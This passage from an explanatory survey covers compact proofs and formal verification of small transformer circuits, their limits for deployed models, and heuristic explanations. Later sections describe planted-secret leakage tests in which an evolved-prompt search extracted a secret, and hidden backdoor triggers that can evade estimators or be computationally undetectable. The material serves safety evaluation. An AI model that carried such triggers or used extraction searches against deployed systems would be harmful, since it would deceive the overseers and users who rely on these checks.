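The researchers leave both error terms to future work, though they expect existing methods to handle them. The terms are probably very small, since rounding can change the count only where two quantities are almost equal. But the published bounds are not quite proofs about the deployed model, or even about the exact one.

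### Modular addition with an MLP

The Max-of-4 model has no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer model that does most of its computation in an MLP. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its attention is fixed, so each input number always gets the same weight.

The model turns a number $a$ into a point on a circle at angle $ka$, for each of a few frequencies $k$. Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ gives a point on the line at angle $k(a+b)/2$. The MLP then doubles the angle to $k(a+b)$, and the model scores each candidate answer $c$ by how closely $kc$ matches that angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the model on every input, but hadn't explained how the neurons do it.

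Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own phase $\phi$, an offset to the angle it responds to. Its effect on the output has an offset of almost exactly $2\phi$. With the phases spread around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

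The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

This interpretation makes a short proof possible. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to compress, and an absolute-value half. In the absolute-value half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the width of each rectangle and the position of its phase limit its error for any $a$, $b$ and $c$. The program needs to go through the neurons only once instead of running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

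| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The proved bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The rectangles overestimate the area under some stretches of the curve and underestimate it under neighbouring ones. These differences partly cancel, but the researchers couldn't find a way to calculate by how much without heavy computation. Max-of-4 has much the same problem.

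Yip and colleagues trained 151 models and found that in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100, the measured errors were all below 0.1, and the median proved bound was 0.40. The interpretation therefore applies to more than one training run.

These results bound the error of one step in the MLP, not the accuracy of the whole model. For any single frequency, some wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/59) \approx 99.4\%$ as high as the right one, so accuracy depends on how the frequencies combine. The researchers could check accuracy directly by running the models on every pair, and the models got every pair right.

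The integral also implies that the scores shrink toward zero for certain values of $a-b$, but a formula without this shrinkage fits the full model's logits better ($R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, which the integral leaves out. This frequency strengthens the right answer exactly where the main frequency is weak.

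### Combining permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy bounds for whole networks with a hidden ReLU layer. In their main example, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group $S_5$, so there are 14,400 pairs of inputs.

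Two earlier teams had studied the same kind of network and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Groups of neurons correspond to pairs of vectors from a small set, and applying a rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within that set. As a result, the score for answer $z$ on inputs $x$ and $y$ depends, to a good approximation, only on the combination

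$$x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$$

where $\star$ means doing one rearrangement after another and $x^{-1}$ undoes $x$. For the right answer, this combination always leaves everything in place.

Their program first builds an idealized network that has exactly this symmetry. There, the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin on every input, so comparing the 120 candidates once is enough for all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealized ones, and it counts an input as correct if a difference that large could not overturn the margin. The program uses the description of the algorithm only as a hint, and the bound it returns must be valid even if the description is false.

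The resulting proofs ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The other 55% may work somewhat differently, or the bounds may be too loose. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound that took less computation than brute force when they used only the two earlier explanations.

Their result is fairly good evidence that the new explanation contains something the old ones lacked. The old ones may still be true, since someone might find a better way to turn them into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues under the same method.

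### What an induction proof would have to change

The studies by Gross, Yip and Wu and their colleagues all concern small networks trained on a single mathematical task, and don't cover induction heads or pretrained language models. As Gross and colleagues note, Nichani, Damian and Lee proved in 2024 that gradient descent creates induction heads in a much simplified two-layer transformer. That theorem is about what training produces under its assumptions, whereas a compact proof starts from a particular set of trained weights and doesn't depend on how they were produced.

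The averaging argument works for Max-of-4 because each position's attention weight depends only on the number there, the last number and the position. It doesn't apply directly to induction circuits, where the key at a position also contains the previous token. Replacing one token therefore changes two terms in the sum, its own and the next position's, so the terms no longer separate. Treating neighbouring pairs of tokens as the units might work, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs. The proof would also need a bound on how often the previous-token head attends elsewhere, and that error would add noise to the next layer's attention scores.

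Pretrained models also have layer normalization and MLPs, and their tasks usually have no exact rule for the right answer. For natural text, one would have to choose a narrow task with a definite answer or prove a bound on average loss over a specified distribution. Gross and colleagues explain how to adapt their programs to loss, but consider it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models.

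### Length and tightness as a grade

Gross and colleagues propose using compact proofs to grade explanations more than to certify large models. They reason that a better explanation should lead to a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both. *Evaluating Explanations*, which sets out general criteria for good explanations, endorses the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

There is some evidence for this principle. Several of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the table of attention scores is a single column times a single row. The bound tended to be tighter in models where this assumption was closer to true, even though the length of the proof hardly changed. For one family of proofs, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

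Gross and colleagues also count the values each proof's program has to look up, as a measure of how much the proof leaves unexplained. Brute force looks up 64 logits for each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof needs about $2^{14}$ and the low-rank QK proof about $2^{12}$. Shorter proofs leave less unexplained on this measure, partly because looking up more values takes more operations, which makes a proof longer.

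A proof should be judged by both its length and the tightness of its bound. Brute force gives a perfectly tight bound without explaining anything, and a program that always returns 0 is very short but useless as a bound. Across all the proofs in the Max-of-4 study, those that used more understanding of the model gave worse bounds, because they were also designed to be much shorter. Proofs can be compared fairly when they are similar in length, or when one is both shorter and tighter than the other.

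A poor score is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the method of proof rather than the explanation, as when a verifier returns "unknown". The sub-cubic bound doubled when the researchers found a better way to add two contributions, though the model was the same and the explanation of its mechanism hardly changed. Noise causes a similar problem. An explanation can cover everything that affects the model's answers and still score badly because nobody can prove, without a lot of computation, that the rest of the model doesn't affect them.

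The grade also doesn't quite match what people want from an explanation. "The head copies the number it attends to" is short and, for most numbers, true, but checking it still requires multiplying out the whole OV circuit. Gross and colleagues take this as a sign that they don't yet understand how the weights implement copying. That seems a fair conclusion if the aim is to explain the weights, but less so if it is to describe what the head does.

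A lower bound on accuracy also doesn't measure how well an explanation accounts for a model's mistakes. This hardly matters for a model that is right 99.92% of the time, but the docstring model fails on 44% of the altered prompts. Even an explanation that predicted exactly which prompts the model fails on could support a bound of at most 56%. Proving an upper bound too would help, and Gross and colleagues expect that to be straightforward, but matching bounds still wouldn't show that the explanation predicts the right mistakes.

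A good grade is much easier to interpret than a bad one, because a short program that proves a tight bound over $10^{36}$ inputs must be using real regularities in the weights, however people describe them.

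## What a proof about a circuit leaves open for a deployed model

Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues proved bounds for models that each do one mathematical task with an exactly defined right answer. A deployed language model handles open-ended text, its circuits share the network with everything else it has learned, and it runs in rounded arithmetic on graphics chips. We may therefore learn little about how the model behaves in use, even from a complete proof about one of its circuits.

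### Writing down the property

The docstring property is easy to state exactly. On each prompt in a list, the argument that follows the last documented one must have the highest logit. Nobody has a comparable statement of "the model does not deceive its user". A false output isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. Deception also depends on what the model represents as true, so a specification would have to define that representation in terms of activations. Researchers could train a small classifier to read it from the activations, but a theorem would then be about the classifier's output. The proof wouldn't settle whether the classifier tracks what the model represents, which is an empirical question.

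Keeping a secret is easier to specify, though still not easy. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, define a leak using a judge, a program that decides whether an output counts as one. In their experiments, the judge strips the output down to letters and digits and looks for a particular 16-character secret. It also decodes parts of the output once from base64, a common text encoding. This definition is exact enough to prove things about, but a model that spelled the secret backwards would pass. The judge also can't distinguish between a model revealing the secret and only repeating it from the prompt.

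Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI seeks guarantees about a system's effects on the world. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the modelled world. However, the world model or the specification may be wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes a gap between specification and implementation from a gap between the world and the specification. A proof about the system can close the first gap but not the second, in which the system does what was specified but the specification is wrong.

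Neel Somani, who built the verified three-edge quote circuit, raises a different objection in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He argues that no foreseeable method can verify a frontier model over unrestricted inputs, even if someone could define "harmful". He expects any agenda that relies on global guarantees to end in "either vacuity or false confidence". That seems right for a general chatbot, but it is less convincing for a system that controls a well-understood machine, where engineers may already have a good world model and a limited range of inputs.

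### Bounding everything outside the circuit

Suppose someone proves that a circuit always lowers the logit of a forbidden token by 5. The rest of the model might still raise it by 8, so a proof about the whole model has to bound that contribution too, like $R$ in the induction inequality.

This containment problem is worse for claims that a behaviour never happens. One working circuit can be enough to show that a model can close quotation marks, but a proof that it never does so has to rule out every route. If closing quotation marks had been dangerous, disabling the two heads that Somani studied would hardly have reduced it, because the model had a backup route.

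Hadad and colleagues close this gap for small vision networks by proving that the circuit and the network stay close over a whole region. None of the studies described so far gives a similar proof for a circuit in an ordinary pretrained language model.

For some properties, there is a much simpler solution than a circuit proof. Feng and Stiller point out that a deployer can put a trusted filter after the model to replace every output that a judge flags with a fixed safe reply. This guarantee holds whatever the model's circuits do, but it is only as good as the judge. Circuit proofs would be most valuable for properties that no output filter can check, such as deception, but those are also the hardest to specify.

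### What the hardware computes

In exact arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't matter. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it does:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

The 1 disappears in the first calculation because the nearest available number to $10^8 + 1$ is $10^8$. A graphics chip may add numbers in a different order when it processes several prompts together. If two logits are close, the change in order can change the next token and everything after it.

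Feng and Stiller's experiments show that running prompts in groups rather than one at a time can change whether a model leaks a secret. They planted secrets in versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models with about 8 and 32 billion parameters, and trained the models to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 combinations of model version and secret, they ran the same 4,096 prompts twice, first in groups of eight and then one at a time. The model leaked the secret in at least one run in 2,658 cases, and in only one run in 342 of these. One of the 48 overall verdicts changed from leaking to safe. On the original models, about a third of the outputs differed between the two runs, though none leaked.

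Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every output. The differences probably come from rounding, but the two runs also used different execution paths, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a claim that the model never leaks on these prompts is incomplete unless it specifies how the model is run.

The verifier may also analyse a different program from the one in use, because it usually works on an exported copy. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the two can differ. An exporter that records one run of the model can miss branches that the run didn't take. A copy with the wrong attention mask, the setting that determines which tokens a head can attend to, may run without error, and a certificate for it would be valid but apply to the wrong computation. The paper also cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who showed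 that numerical error can be exploited to refute robustness claims.

TorchLean uses a single Lean definition of a network to run it, train it and prove theorems about it. It includes a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, so the theorems can account for rounding. But the fast code for graphics chips remains outside the proofs. Where George and colleagues only test whether such code agrees with its Lean definition, they record the agreement as an assumption.

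The project's certificates for trained weights cover small networks. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the Lean checker certified 318 of 360 test images against small changes to every pixel, while the classifier labeled 349 correctly. On 30 cases from a standard verification benchmark, the methods inside Lean certified at most six. A stronger outside tool produced bounds for 13, and the project trusts such results only after the Lean checker has replayed them. Even the six certificates produced inside Lean depend on ordinary floating-point calculations, which Lean's kernel can't check.

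### What Lean has checked about transformers

Most of the Lean results about transformers concern architectures rather than trained weights. TorchLean, for example, defines attention mathematically and relates faster ways of computing it to that definition. Two posts on a personal blog, *Classifying the RoPE Commutant* (2026) and *Multi-Head Foldability* (2026), concern a common method of encoding position by rotating queries and keys. Both report Lean proofs about which further rotations can be built into the weights without changing what an attention block computes.

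Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) give a more substantial example in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*. They ask how many heads a one-layer attention-only model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. The model reads the bits, followed by a fixed query token, and answers from the residual stream at that token.

Because the query is fixed, the unnormalized attention weight at each position depends only on that position's bit. Any quantity that depends on a single bit takes just two values, so it is linear in the bit. The same is true of the weight multiplied by the value. After the final readout, a head therefore contributes a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits $x$:

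$$\frac{A^\top x + b}{C^\top x + d}, \qquad C^\top x + d > 0$$

A model with one head answers yes when this ratio plus some constant $c$ is positive. Multiplying by the denominator gives

$$c\,(C^\top x + d) + A^\top x + b > 0$$

which is a single linear inequality. One head can therefore compute only functions that a weighted vote of the bits can compute. Exclusive-or isn't one of them, so it needs two heads.

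With $H$ heads, multiplying by all the denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most $H$. The number of heads must therefore be at least the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the right answers. This lower bound isn't always exact, since Viswanathan and colleagues found a ten-bit function for which degree 2 is enough but the model needs at least three heads. It is exact for functions that depend only on how many bits are 1, where the number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as the count rises from 0 to $n$. For example, working out whether the count is odd takes exactly $n$ heads.

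The question came from a model trained on modular addition. Parity was hard to read from any single head's output, but researchers could read it almost perfectly from the heads together. The theorem gives a structural reason for the difficulty with single heads, but it doesn't identify what the trained heads compute. None of these Lean projects proves a theorem about a circuit in a trained language model.

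### Large models with short lists, small models with large domains

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. The top-token certificates that don't depend on sampled error terms cover its first attention layer, and Somani's exact proof covers three edges in a model of the same dimensions. Exhaustive enumeration can handle far larger models because it only has to run them. Feng and Stiller's complete checks were run on a model with about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but covered only 4,096 prompts per secret. Gross and colleagues covered about $10^{36}$ inputs to a tiny model. No result described so far covers a domain anywhere near that large for a frontier-sized model.

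The planted secrets also show that checking only some prompts can miss a leak. When prompts were run one at a time, 30 of the 48 combinations leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those 30 combinations. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Even a complete check doesn't establish how the model will respond to other prompts. A separate search, which evolved its own prompts, extracted one secret that the one-at-a-time check had cleared. This was the case whose verdict had depended on batching. The search also ran the model differently, so the new wording may not be the only reason it extracted the secret.

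### Why absence is hard to certify

Anyone can confirm a reported leak by running the prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that certifying that a model has no leaks is co-NP-complete for general models that always produce the same output for a given prompt. So unless NP = co-NP, no proof system can give every leak-free model a certificate of manageable size that a program can check quickly.

Random sampling makes exact certification even harder. Suppose the claim is that no prompt causes a leak with a probability above 1%. A single leak no longer refutes the claim, and even for one prompt, the verifier may have to count how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak.

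Some simple attention models are much easier to verify. If a model has one layer and one head, a program can choose the worst permitted token at each position separately, as in Ataei's method for a single head.

Two layers that can each attend to the whole prompt are enough to make the problem hard, even with one head per layer. Feng and Stiller show this with a puzzle called MAX-CUT, where the goal is to divide points into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated. In a triangle, any division separates at most two of the three links. Their model reads a prompt in which each free token assigns one point to a group. The first layer computes summaries for pairs of points, the second adds them up, and the model leaks if the number of separated links reaches a threshold. For a triangle with a threshold of three, certifying the model means showing that no division separates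 all three links. That takes only eight checks, but the number of divisions doubles with every added point.

This is a worst-case result about models built to be difficult, so trained models may be easier. The result doesn't depend on very close decisions, since the logit margins in the construction are not exponentially small.

Feng and Stiller also find an efficient algorithm for models whose early layers only look back a short distance before one final head attends to the whole text. They don't discuss induction, but an idealized induction circuit seems to fit, because its first head looks back only one position. For a chosen pair of competing next tokens, the algorithm would only have to track pairs of neighbouring tokens.

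Real previous-token heads put some attention elsewhere, which violates the assumption about short distances. Real models also have many heads, and even two heads in a single layer make exact certification hard. For a fixed number of heads, approximate certification remains tractable if the model's logit margin isn't too small.

### Estimates that assume no hidden structure

The proved accuracy bounds for small models were often loose because the proofs had to assume that structureless noise adds up in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work on compact proofs, sees this as a reason to give up proof as the long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no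 structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of $\pi$. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, which is reasonable to believe until someone finds a pattern. In the earlier example of four random matrices, a heuristic explanation would use the typical size of an entry in their product instead of the much larger worst case.

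To compare explanations, ARC counts how many bits of surprise they leave:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation has to include. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits as input. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads. That is one bit of surprise per input, or 256 bits in total.

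Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits. Examining the two halves more closely gives better explanations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
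|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is barely worth including in the explanation, because it makes the two halves only slightly more likely to disagree, raising the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The last pattern makes one half the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Only this last explanation is a proof. The others give estimates that change once someone points out more structure.

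The two terms play much the same roles as proof length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added. This makes it easier to compare a short, loose proof with a long, tight one. For a realistic network, though, someone still has to decide how many bits to assign to an explanation.

ARC has also supported a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest number in a list. Gabriel Wu's draft roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. This is encouraging, but running random inputs through such a small model would also give a good estimate.

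The entry *Heuristic explanations* in an online survey of AI safety research describes ARC's current goal, which is more demanding: to find methods whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Such methods would be most useful for rare behaviours. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An explanation of the mechanism might reveal a risk that the tests missed.

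The main objection is that an estimate, unlike a proof, doesn't guarantee anything. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. If the explanation omits the trigger, an estimator that relies on it may treat the relevant weights as noise and return a risk of almost zero. A sound verifier would either find the problem or return "unknown". Even a correct estimate for random inputs offers little protection against someone who knows the trigger and uses it every time.

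ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. It expects it will have to fit the explanation during training to account for how a trigger got into the model. The search may still fail against a deliberate attack. Feng and Stiller cite work showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor in a classifier can be computationally undetectable.

### Proof or practical use

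Somani thinks that interpretability should aim to make models debuggable, meaning that researchers could trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and certify that the change preserves the desired behaviour over a bounded domain. He compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can prove that certain routines are memory-safe even though nobody can prove that the Chrome browser will never crash. For a language model, a similar claim might be that a particular circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in the domain.

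These claims cover every input in the domain, and Somani argues that only formal methods can make claims of impossibility precise. He requires an explanation to be sufficient but not unique, and a formal search should expose any bypass. This partly answers the finding by Méloux and colleagues that one small network can have thousands of valid explanations. But the search exposes bypasses only if the formal problem includes the whole model, which brings back the containment problem.

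Somani contrasts his view with those of two interpretability researchers, Neel Nanda and Leo Gao. As he summarizes them, Nanda favours working on real models and judging progress by empirical feedback, even when understanding remains partial. Gao defends a longer-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

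Researchers can already use the practical approach on models that no proof method can handle. Attribution graphs, for example, have given some insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tests with planted secrets also provide feedback, since the auditors know what they should find. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* argues that "we must build the object we can verify," and Somani's own strongest result required a modified model.

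But practical success can't support a claim that something never happens, because a method might find 95% of planted problems and miss the kind that matters most. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an important safety question has a bounded domain. The domain might be bounded for a model that fills in a form with a few permitted values, but it isn't for an assistant that reads arbitrary web pages. For that assistant, a proof over 1,280 prompts is mainly a very careful regression test.

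### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing formal proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems about the number of attention heads in about 9.5 hours, without human input after the first prompt. Researchers later had a model write the Lean versions. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) provides Lean certificates for nine conjectures reportedly solved by a frontier model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, a collection of proofs by AI agents and mathematicians, includes one with 10,445 lines of Lean. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proposes that suitable theoretical results in machine learning should increasingly come with Lean proofs.

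People still have to decide what the proof is about. Viswanathan and colleagues report that stating the problem precisely and fixing the model took considerable human effort, and they reviewed the resulting theorems. The study of the conjectures stresses that Lean's acceptance establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement means the same as the informal conjecture. A file can also pass because someone added an unproved axiom or used one of a few commands that bypass the usual checks, though others can search for those commands automatically.

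Making proofs about circuits easier to produce might do more than save time. Gross argues in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* that formal proof would let people trust explanations that an automated system finds. Automated provers could also try thousands of ways to bound a model's error terms, and might find more improvements like the one that doubled the sub-cubic bound for Max-of-4.

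Gross names unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck, and a better prover helps with it only if a short proof exists. The co-NP result gives a reason to expect that some true claims of absence have no short proof. Progress on theory is also uncertain. *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, the Manifund funding page for the work on attention heads, says the most likely cause of failure is that the problem is too hard for current AI research systems. It adds that even if these systems solve the problem for single layers, the results may not combine cleanly once the theory includes MLPs and several layers.
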